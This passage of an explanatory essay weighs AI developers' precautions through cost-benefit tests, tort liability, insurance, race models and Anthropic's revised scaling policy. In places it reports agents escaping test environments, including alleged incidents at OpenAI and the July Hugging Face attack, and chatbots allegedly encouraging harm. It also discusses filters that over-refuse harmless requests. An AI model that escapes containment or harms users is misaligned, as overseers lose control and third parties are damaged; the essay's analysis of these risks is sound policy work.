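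The test corrects well for bias. A firm that assesses its own precautions has an incentive to overestimate their cost and underestimate the harm they prevent. If the developer's estimate of C's benefit were a third of the true figure, multiplying it by 3 would correct the error.

If the estimates are accurate, however, the test wastes money. Spending $3 million on C would prevent $1 million of harm, while spending it on something like A for three other products might prevent $15 million. This is a good reason to look for better precautions elsewhere, but a weak reason to do nothing, since a firm that skips C and keeps the $3 million as profit doesn't make anybody safer.

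Keating (2003), in *Pressing Precaution Beyond the Point of Cost-Justification*, defends stricter care on moral grounds. He imagines that equipment has fallen on a television technician during a broadcast of *Baywatch* to a billion people. Saving the technician's life means interrupting the programme for half an hour. If each viewer would pay five cents to keep watching, they would pay $50 million in total, and a cost-benefit calculation might favour carrying on with the broadcast. Keating thinks carrying on would be plainly wrong, because slight disappointment cannot outweigh a death, however many viewers feel it.

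Keating's argument applies to "devastating injury", meaning early death or severe harm that nobody can fully undo. He argues that it is unfair to impose a significant risk of such injury on some people for trivial benefits to others. He defends two standards from American regulation. The "safe" standard requires a firm to eliminate every significant risk of devastating injury, whatever the cost. The "feasible" standard requires it to eliminate only the significant risks it can without crippling the activity. He accepts ordinary cost-benefit reasoning for injuries that money can repair, because the injurer can compensate the victims afterwards.

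Under the feasible standard, the developer's decision about C depends on the type of accident. If the accident would kill people and a 0.5% yearly chance counts as significant, the developer should adopt C, because spending $3 million would not cripple a firm with $200 million. If the accident would only destroy property, the developer could stop after B. Keating allows this because victims can get compensation, but this firm could pay at most $200 million of the $500 million, which weakens the case for stopping at B.

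Economists object that taking more than cost-justified care makes people worse off. Keating cites Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who argued that an earlier version of his view would clearly leave everyone worse off, and Guido Calabresi, who worried about spending millions to save a few identifiable people when the money could protect many more. Keating replies that there is almost always a more efficient way to spend money on saving lives, so a society that strictly followed this logic would keep refusing to save identifiable people in danger.

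Keating's argument is strongest when the benefit of taking a risk really is trivial, such as releasing a slightly better chatbot a month earlier. It is weaker when the precaution could itself do serious harm. A filter that blocks a doctor's question about a poison could lead to a death, and he allows trade-offs between comparable harms. A developer would then have to estimate how many people each option would hurt, which is close to what the economists recommend.

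### Deciding when the probabilities are guesses

The developer's 2% is a guess, and the developer can't quickly correct it from experience. A firm with a 2% yearly risk of an accident has an 82% chance of going ten years without one, so a clean record is weak evidence that the firm is safe.

It is often easier to ask how high the risk would have to be for each measure to pay for itself. Suppose A removes half of the original risk, B a quarter and C a tenth, whatever that risk is. Each measure then breaks even when the original yearly chance of an accident equals the measure's cost divided by the product of the share of risk it removes and the $500 million of harm.

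| Measure | Yearly cost | Share of original risk removed | Break-even chance of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | 50% | 0.4% |
| B | $2 million | 25% | 1.6% |
| C | $3 million | 10% | 6% |

If one manager thinks the original risk is 1% and another thinks it is 5%, they can still agree to adopt A and reject C, and only need to argue about B. The developer should also vary its other assumptions, which HSE's guidance calls sensitivity analysis. At a 2% risk, if B removed a fifth of the original risk instead of a quarter, it would only break even, so it deserves a closer look than A.

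When experts' estimates differ widely, the average can lead to a different decision from the middle estimate. Suppose three equally credible experts put the risk at 1%, 2% and 18%. Two of them would reject C, but the average is 7%. At that risk, C would prevent $3.5 million of harm and be worth adopting. Since this result depends almost entirely on one expert, the firm should find out why that expert is so worried before it spends the money.

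A firm may also be able to wait for better evidence. Suppose the developer has A and B in place and thinks there is a 10% chance that an accident would do $5 billion of harm, ten times its main estimate. C would prevent $10 million of expected harm a year if the higher figure is right and $1 million otherwise. The average is $1.9 million, less than C's $3 million cost. A test that showed which figure was right would let the firm adopt C only if the harm was high enough to justify it. The firm would have a one in ten chance of gaining $7 million, so the test is worth up to $700,000.

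Whether the developer should delay its release for the test depends on how it releases the model. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can release now and add C later if the test finds a problem. If it publishes the weights, it cannot add C to copies people have already downloaded, so it has a reason to wait if the test and the delay together cost less than $700,000. Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that the hacking abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

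Waiting makes less sense if the worst case is bad enough. If there were a 10% chance of $50 billion of harm, C would prevent $10.9 million a year on average. A developer running its own model should then adopt C straight away and use the test to decide whether to keep it. The test may also be inconclusive, as Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 was.

### Signs of too much precaution and too little

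When attackers are rare, a high rate of false alarms may be unavoidable and doesn't necessarily mean that a firm is taking too much precaution. Suppose one request in a million comes from an attacker, and a filter catches it but also blocks 0.05% of harmless requests. The filter would then block about 500 harmless requests for every attacker. If each of those refusals costs the user 50 cents, stopping one attacker costs users about $250, which is worthwhile if the average attack would do more than $250 of harm.

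One sign that a firm is taking too much precaution is that it could relax a safeguard and lose hardly any protection. Anthropic's first prototype filters were probably an example. The company's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, and that an updated version did about as well in automated tests with far fewer refusals. Another sign is that people start working around a precaution. If reviewers receive so many alerts that they approve them without reading them, or engineers move their work to systems without monitoring, an extra rule may increase the risk.

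Too little precaution is harder to notice, because nothing may go wrong for years. One warning sign is that the firm has not adopted a measure that would pay for itself even at the lowest risk anyone at the firm considers plausible. Others are a run of similar near misses with no change in safeguards, and a new model that is much more capable than the last but has the same protections.

A firm should also be suspicious if its precautions have never inconvenienced anyone. A filter that never refuses a legitimate request is probably too loose, since a slightly stricter setting would catch more attacks while refusing few legitimate requests. Similarly, if removing some cyberattack material really did little damage to the coding ability of Moonshot's model, the company had good reason to try removing more, because the released model could still exploit four-fifths of the flaws in the test.

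## What liability and insurance ask of a firm that has obeyed the rules

If the developer in the last example adopts measure A but not B and then has an accident, a court may consider the same figures the developer's managers did. The victims' lawyers would point out that B would have cost $2 million a year and prevented $2.5 million of expected harm. The developer could answer that no statute required B, which helps in American law but usually doesn't decide the case.

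### Why obeying a statute is only evidence of care

Most American liability for accidents comes from the common law, which judges have built case by case. It requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. If a firm breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, courts often treat the breach as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

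Obeying a statute has a weaker effect. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the common law in volumes called Restatements, which courts often follow. Under section 16 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), compliance is evidence that a firm was not negligent, but a court can still find that the firm should have taken further precautions. A firm is not negligent, however, for omitting a precaution that would have required it to break a statute. If a privacy law forbade a developer to store users' conversations, for example, a court could not find it negligent for failing to search old conversations for signs of misuse.

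Compliance is more persuasive when the statute covers the precaution in dispute. SB 53 mostly requires developers to write, publish and report things, so a developer that proved full compliance would show a court very little about whether its test environment was secure.

Following the rest of the industry is not a full defence either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed forecasts that sent other tugs to shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, and the radio statute covered transmitters for distress calls, not receivers. Judge Learned Hand still held the tugs' owner liable. Receivers were cheap and fairly reliable, and Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A judge might similarly hold an AI developer liable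 for omitting a filter that adds 1% to its computing costs, even if most developers omit it.

Hand later put the reasoning into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank with its cargo of flour while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident, *P*, the loss it would cause, *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions, *B*. Omitting the precautions is negligent if

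*B* < *PL*.

Hand concluded that someone should have been aboard during working hours. When a court considers one additional precaution, *PL* should be the expected harm it would have prevented. The formula then matches the economists' spending rule. The developer would be negligent to omit measure B but not measure C, which costs more than the harm it prevents. Judges usually tell juries only to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, so a verdict may not match the formula's result.

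Compliance is sometimes a complete defence, most often because federal law overrides state law. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred a patient's claims about a heart catheter that the federal drug regulator had approved after a detailed review, because Congress had forbidden states to add their own requirements for such devices. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court allowed a musician who had lost an arm to sue over a drug's warning label, although the same regulator had approved the label. Congress had not written a similar ban for drugs. For many products, Texas presumes that a manufacturer that met a mandatory federal safety standard is not liable, but the victim can rebut the presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate.

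No federal statute gives developers of frontier AI this protection, and SB 53 leaves their other legal duties in place.

### Negligence or strict liability for developers

Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that AI developers already owe an ordinary duty of care to everyone their work foreseeably endangers. One of their examples, from 2024, resembles what happened at Hugging Face two years later. In it, researchers testing a model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The developer could be liable for inadequate containment even if it had never released the model.

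Courts also give weight to industry standards that no regulation requires. If most developers monitor their agents during testing, one that does not will find it harder to argue that it took reasonable care. One firm's voluntary precaution can therefore become part of what courts expect of its competitors.

The main weakness of this account is that hardly any court has applied it to a general-purpose model. Van der Merwe and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows exactly how judges will define a developer's duty, and that states may differ. They consider liability a useful supplement to regulation, but would choose regulation if they could have only one.

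In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil raises a more basic objection to relying on negligence. A negligence case is usually about a particular precaution that the defendant omitted. But nobody knows how to make the most capable models reliably do what their developers intend, so a developer could take every known precaution and still impose a large risk by releasing its model. Weil would make developers strictly liable for harm from dangerous AI systems, which would give them a reason to consider whether to release a model at all.

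Courts already apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Developing frontier AI might qualify, since few firms do it and the risks could be very large. But Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that courts rarely classify new activities as abnormally dangerous, and usually don't impose this kind of liability on a manufacturer after a dangerous object has left its control. Product liability, which is partly strict, might also apply, but American courts have mostly declined to treat software as a product unless it is part of a physical one.

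For disasters too large for any firm to pay for, Weil also proposes that courts add punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Suppose an AI system does $1 million of damage, and each accident of this kind has a one in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected uncompensated harm is about $100 million, so a court would add roughly that amount. The developer would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it was still able to.

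This proposal directly addresses the problem that a bankrupt firm cannot pay. But to set the award, a jury would have to estimate something that has never happened, and it might be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. In this example they would be 100 times the compensation, so judges probably could not adopt the proposal in full on their own.

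Strict liability may also discourage useful work. A developer pays for the harm its model does but collects only part of the benefit, while customers and the public get the rest. If a model did $200 million of good and $50 million of unavoidable harm, but the developer could charge for only $40 million of the good, a strictly liable developer would withdraw it. Governments could subsidise such models, but they would first have to identify them.

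### What victims would have to prove

Whichever form of liability applies, victims normally have to show that the developer's conduct or its model caused their loss. Someone whose bank password has been stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which developer's. Even a victim who knows may have to work out what part the developer, a company that adapted the model, an operator and the thief each played.

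Courts usually require victims to prove that the defendant more likely than not caused their harm, a standard called the balance of probabilities. Suppose 40 out of every 100 attempted attacks on hospitals succeed without an AI model's help and 60 succeed with it. The model accounts for 20 of those 60 successes, so the chance that it made the difference in any one of them is a third. If nobody can tell which 20 they were, every hospital could lose its case, and the developer would then pay nothing even though its model had increased the number of successful attacks by half.

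A court may refuse to hold a developer responsible for a criminal's misuse of its AI if the developer could not have foreseen the crime. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, published warnings from experts and developers make it easier to show that some misuse was foreseeable. But courts have shielded manufacturers, including gun makers, from liability even for foreseeable crimes, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society.

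OpenAI has raised several of these defences in suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. One plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

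Harm spread over many people is also hard to sue over. If a faulty shopping assistant costs 10 million people $3 each, the total is $30 million, but nobody will hire a lawyer over $3. Some harms, such as damage to an election, may not give any individual grounds to sue.

The European Union is making some of these cases easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A court can presume that a product that failed to meet mandatory safety rules was defective, and can relax the burden of proof when technical complexity makes a victim's case excessively difficult to prove.

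### The states' suits against OpenAI

In the United States, state attorneys general can sue on behalf of the public over harms spread across many people. As of early December 2026, none of their suits against OpenAI had led to a reported judgment, so the claims were still allegations.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's Attorney General calls the July attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI allegedly tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew could fail. The complaint also alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, assured the public that its tests were under strict control, and broke its internal policies. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI has publicly disclosed only 27 of the more than 80 incidents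 in which it acknowledges losing control of agents.

OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The company points to the technical and independent reports it has published and to the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas in the investigation with little beyond public information, while the company says it has engaged constructively.

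California is suing under a law against unfair or deceptive business practices and under public nuisance, which covers interference with rights a community shares. It is not bringing an ordinary negligence claim.

The penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000, less than SB 53's highest fine for a single violation. If it counted one misleading statement separately for each of a million Californians, each defendant could owe up to $2.5 billion. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and change its practices, which could cost it more than the penalties.

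Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effects on its users. They allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others (Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026)). OpenAI answers that ChatGPT has protections for teenagers and that they use it for less than 15 minutes a day on average. The states want damages, penalties and changes to ChatGPT, and some want to restrict self-improving models until OpenAI can show that those models are aligned with human values (Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026)).

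Florida's June suit comes closest to testing the common law. Its ten claims include two for negligence and two for product liability, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida then asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida's motion cites OpenAI's own calls for restraint against it, with the state arguing that the company had asked the government to "tie them to the mast". No ruling on the motion was publicly known by early December.

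### Whether compliance should protect a firm from lawsuits

*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) assumes that courts make mistakes, so even a firm that takes proper care can be held liable. Suppose a safe product would bring $10 million of benefits, including $2 million of profit for the firm, but there is a 5% chance that a court will wrongly order the firm to pay $60 million. The expected cost of that mistake is $3 million, more than the firm's $2 million profit, so the firm drops the product and society loses the $10 million.

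A regulator can prevent this by examining the product first and protecting firms that meet its standard. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should bar lawsuits in some situations and only reduce damages in others. Their case depends on the regulator learning something useful about the risk in advance. SB 53 gives no agency the job of approving a developer's safeguards, so protecting every firm that complied would protect firms whose safeguards nobody had examined.

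Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a way to provide the missing examination. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that set safety standards and certify developers that chose to take part. In return, those developers would be protected from claims over customers' misuse of their models. This protection is narrower than full immunity and would not, for example, have covered the Hugging Face break-in, because no customer was misusing a model.

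But protecting compliant firms from liability removes their financial reason to do more than the standard requires. In Shavell's example, where the standard requires $70 of care, fear of liability leads the riskiest firm to spend $88.80. If compliance protected it, the firm would spend only $70, and its expected harm would rise from about $14 to $91. Lawmakers who want to protect compliant firms therefore need a stricter standard than they would otherwise, even though it makes low-risk firms overspend.

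Private certifiers might also compete for developers' fees by going easy on them. The government could withdraw a lax certifier's authority, but to recognise lax work it would need much of the expertise that Ball's plan relied on certifiers to supply. Protection from liability seems most defensible when a competent outsider has examined the exact risk that later caused the harm and had the power to demand more precautions. A developer should also expect to lose that protection if it withheld evidence.

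### When insurers induce more care

A firm has less reason to prevent harm if its assets are too small to cover the damages. Insurance can restore some of that incentive, because an insurer that will pay the damages has its own reason to prevent accidents. The insurer can inspect the firm, require safeguards, charge less for safer practices or refuse cover.

The developer considering measures A and B can pay only $200 million of a $500 million loss. Suppose the law made it insure the full amount, and the chance of a successful suit was still 50%. An accident would cost the insurer $250 million on average. If premiums matched expected claims, the developer would pay $5 million a year with no precautions, $2.5 million with A, and $1.25 million with both. A costs $1 million and saves $2.5 million in premiums, so the developer would buy it. B costs $2 million and saves only another $1.25 million,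 so the developer would still refuse it. Full insurance makes up for the developer's limited assets, but premiums still leave out the harm to victims who never sue.

Insurance can also weaken a developer's incentive to take care, which economists call moral hazard. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has adopted A and charges the same premium either way, adopting A saves the developer nothing. Without insurance, the developer would at least have broken even on A.

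Trout examines which of these effects is likely to be larger in a December 2025 study of frontier AI. Insurers have the most room to improve safety where firms cannot pay for all the harm they cause, face strong competition or underestimate their own risks, and Trout thinks all three apply to frontier AI. Whether insurers succeed depends on the kind of risk, the insurer and the market. Trout favours requiring developers to insure against catastrophes with a specialised insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers). Developers could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary, because no outsider would then have money at stake.

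The best evidence for compulsory insurance comes from the Texas oil and gas drillers described earlier, whose environmental record improved after the state required them to buy cover. But those insurers had many wells to compare and long experience of leaks. An insurer of frontier models has a handful of customers, hardly any serious claims and a product that changes every few months, so it would struggle to judge how large a premium discount a new safeguard deserved.

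Catastrophic losses are the hardest to insure. A car insurer can rely on most of its customers having no accident in a given year. But if thousands of companies use the same AI model, one flaw could produce claims from all of them at once and might bankrupt their insurer. Insurers therefore cap what they will pay or exclude the risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

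A cap also affects which precautions an insurer will reward. With a $1 billion limit, an insurer gains from anything that makes a $50 billion accident less likely, but not from an emergency shutdown system that would reduce the damage from $50 billion to $5 billion, because it would pay $1 billion either way. A developer therefore cannot use its premiums to judge whether such a system is worth buying.

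The American nuclear industry partly addresses this problem by sharing losses. If damages from an accident exceed the operator's private insurance, all reactor operators contribute up to a fixed amount, which gives each of them a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar pool of AI developers would have few members, and they would have to let competitors, or someone acting for them, examine their safety practices.

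### Whether extra precautions can be used against a firm

A firm's lawyers may worry that doing more than the law requires will create evidence against it. If a test finds a danger, the result proves that the firm knew about it. California makes this kind of argument in its complaint, citing nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks. A firm can also be held to the precautions it publishes. The state's claim of deception depends partly on what OpenAI told the public about its monitoring and isolated test environments, so a company that had promised less would have given California less to use.

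A firm that takes on a protective task can acquire a new legal duty. If a developer offers to warn hospitals about faults in its model, and a hospital stops running its own checks because of that offer, a court may hold the developer liable for failing to warn.

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence offers some protection to a firm that improves its safeguards after an accident. Victims generally cannot use the improvement to prove negligence, though they can use it for other purposes, such as showing that the improvement was feasible if the firm denies it. The rule covers only steps taken after the victim's own injury. If a developer improved one product after a near miss and left another unchanged, someone later injured by the second product could tell the jury about the improvement.

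A written cost-benefit analysis can count against a firm in court. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?*, Viscusi (2000) gave mock jurors cases in which a car company had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives it would save. The analysis did not protect the company from punitive damages, and jurors tended to award more when the company had placed a higher value on life, perhaps because they used that value as a starting point. A manager who does one calculation for society and another for the firm's own costs should expect a jury to see both, and should be able to explain why the firm followed the first.

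Some firms respond by writing less down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators who deal with computer break-ins. They found that lawyers often direct investigations so that the findings stay confidential, and sometimes tell investigators not to produce a written report or recommendations. This may help the firm in court, but it also keeps engineers from learning the lessons they need.

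For most precautions, the legal risk of acting is probably smaller than the risk of not acting. A developer that skips a precaution to avoid a paper trail loses its best evidence of reasonable care. It still faces a claim if the accident happens, and the victims' experts can work out what the precaution would have cost. The legal risk is greater for a firm that investigates a risk and then does nothing, or announces a safeguard before it works. To avoid this, a firm should record who is responsible for each finding, what they did about it and why they rejected any alternatives, and should publicly describe only the precautions already in place.

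## Deciding what to do when competitors do not follow

A developer that takes every worthwhile precaution may lose customers to one that takes none, and developers often give this as a reason not to do more than the law requires. Whether it is a good reason depends on how much a firm loses by taking a precaution alone and how much its competitors gain.

### A game of two developers

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to be careful. Each careless developer causes a loss of 2 for both, since an accident at one can damage trust in the whole industry. If both are careful, care costs each developer 1. A developer that is careful alone also loses customers to its rival, so care costs it 3 and the rival gains 2. Each cell in the table shows A's result and then B's.

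| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | −1, −1 | −5, 0 |
| A careless | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

If B is careful, A gets 0 by being careless and −1 by being careful. If B is careless, A gets −4 by being careless and −5 by being careful. A does better by being careless either way, and so does B. Both therefore end up with −4, although each would get −1 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

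The result changes if care costs 1 whatever the rival does and gives the rival nothing.

| | B careful | B careless |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | −1, −1 | −3, −2 |
| A careless | −2, −3 | −4, −4 |

Here each firm spends 1 to avoid a loss of 2, so each is careful whatever the other does. Accidents are just as harmful as before, but customers no longer move to the careless firm. A developer that cites competition as its reason for skipping a precaution should therefore check that it would lose customers by taking it.

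Both tables leave out harm to outsiders. Suppose each careless developer also does them 3 units of harm. In the first game, society's total loss, including the developers' own, is then 14 when both are careless. If A alone becomes careful, A loses another 1, but B gains 4 and outsiders avoid 3 units of harm, so society's total loss falls to 8.

Liability could change A's choice. Being careless saves A only 1 and does 3 of harm to outsiders, so A would choose care if it expected to pay for more than 1 of that harm. This assumes that B does no extra harm when it takes over A's customers.

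### What models of AI races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so safety slows a team down. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the winner's safety level. Each team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams.

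Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*. Doing so is worthwhile if

*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*),

which is the same as *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than that. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers that chance to 60%. If the lead also grew to 0.5, the leader could afford to be completely safe.

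Armstrong and colleagues modeled a race to build AI and found that it can become more dangerous when there are more teams, when the teams are more hostile to one another, or when they know more about one another's capabilities. In the model, two teams that knew they were level would take no precautions. The model assumes that one winner takes everything, which poorly describes companies that sell competing products for years. But it suggests that a developer with a clear lead has the least excuse for neglecting precautions.

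Robert Trager and colleagues have since developed more general models. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) shows that better safety technology may not reduce total risk, because competitors can respond by moving faster. If a safeguard halved the risk of each release and a developer then released models twice as often, total risk would stay the same. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that the effect of knowing rivals' capabilities depends on the race, so openness is not always dangerous.

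*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) looks for ways to change the conditions that discourage firms from cooperating on safety. It argues that developers cooperate more easily when they trust each other, when they all benefit greatly if everyone is careful and all suffer if everyone is careless, and when a firm loses little by being the only careful one and gains little by being the only careless one.

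Changing one number can be enough to make each developer careful when it trusts the other to be. If a careless firm gained only 0.5 from a careful rival's lost customers, it would get −1.5 by being careless alone, which is worse than the −1 it would get if both were careful. To bring about such changes, Askell and colleagues suggest correcting misconceptions about AI development, working together on shared research problems, opening development to more scrutiny, and rewarding firms that follow safety standards.

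### Anthropic's rewritten policy

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the frontier safety framework it had first published in September 2023, and explicitly changed its precautions because of competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had still described the policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards made the risk acceptable. Many people understood this as a promise to pause if necessary, whatever anyone else did.

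The promise always had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023, Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also have made a case to the US government for regulation.

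Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped the company's implied commitment to pause. Anthropic argued that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful one stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

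Anthropic gave three practical reasons in its announcement. Test results had been too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments that a model was dangerous. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For example, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, had judged that protecting a model from the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

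The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could automate AI research, Anthropic plans to fund ambitious security projects, keep central records of all its critical development work and systematically test how its models behave. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers would make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, could use or steal the model in a way that made a catastrophe significantly more likely.

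An appendix to Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains three commitments that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of research has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
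|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
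| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these commitments requires a delay if several developers build such models at about the same time and some have weak safeguards, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. The commitment for a company in the lead may seldom apply, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted in ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

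### Arguments over the change

Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and defended it in a personal capacity. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that it had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

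In the online discussion of Karnofsky's post, one critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The critic argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it wants. Karnofsky replied that he had always expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He had also seen the policy mainly as a route to regulation, and political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of his hopes.

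Williams and Freund initially disliked the rewrite but came to see it more favourably. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk too high but justifies a release will attract much less attention. Other companies had modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might now weaken them too. They also think that if collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.

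In its favour, they note that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, promised regular public reports on its overall level of risk and set detailed safety goals. They also doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy, because it would either have fallen behind or used its exception. They think it was better to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour.

Admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than secretly planning to break it. However, Anthropic could have replaced the promise with others it could keep. Williams and Freund suggest promising to spend a minimum amount on its safety goals, or to get board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability level. Neither would give competitors much of an advantage.

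Under its old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could relax them if it showed that competitors were lax. Under the rewritten policy, it begins with weaker commitments and strengthens them if competitors are careful or it has a clear lead. Uncertainty about what competitors are doing, which used to favour safety, now favours continuing development.

### When a costly threshold discourages honesty

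Williams and Freund report another argument for the rewrite, that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had passed a threshold could trigger a pause.

Suppose managers think there is a 60% chance that their model has passed a threshold. If passing means adding a $1 million filter, they lose little by assuming that it has. If it means a pause that costs $500 million, they have a strong reason to order another test or look for a flaw in the last one. Consistent with this, Anthropic adopted moderately costly protections for Claude Opus 4 on inconclusive evidence, but rewrote its policy before reaching thresholds with much costlier requirements.

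Removing a costly requirement makes it easier for a company to admit a danger, but it also removes the protection. To keep more of both the candor and the protection, a company could let an outsider decide whether its model had passed the threshold. It could also split the requirement into several cheaper steps, so that no single test result would cost it $500 million.

The old exception would not have solved the problem, because it would have encouraged Anthropic to argue that its model made little difference. The new policy may have a similar weakness, because the first commitment in the table requires Anthropic to delay only if it concludes that its model is highly capable and that the company has a clear lead. Anthropic would have a financial reason to doubt both.

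The definition of a highly capable model leaves room for such doubts. According to ABC News, METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's own help. That sounds close to the policy's threshold, but the threshold is about overall capabilities and compares progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed significantly. In July, Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI.

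### Whether a careful firm helps anyone by falling behind

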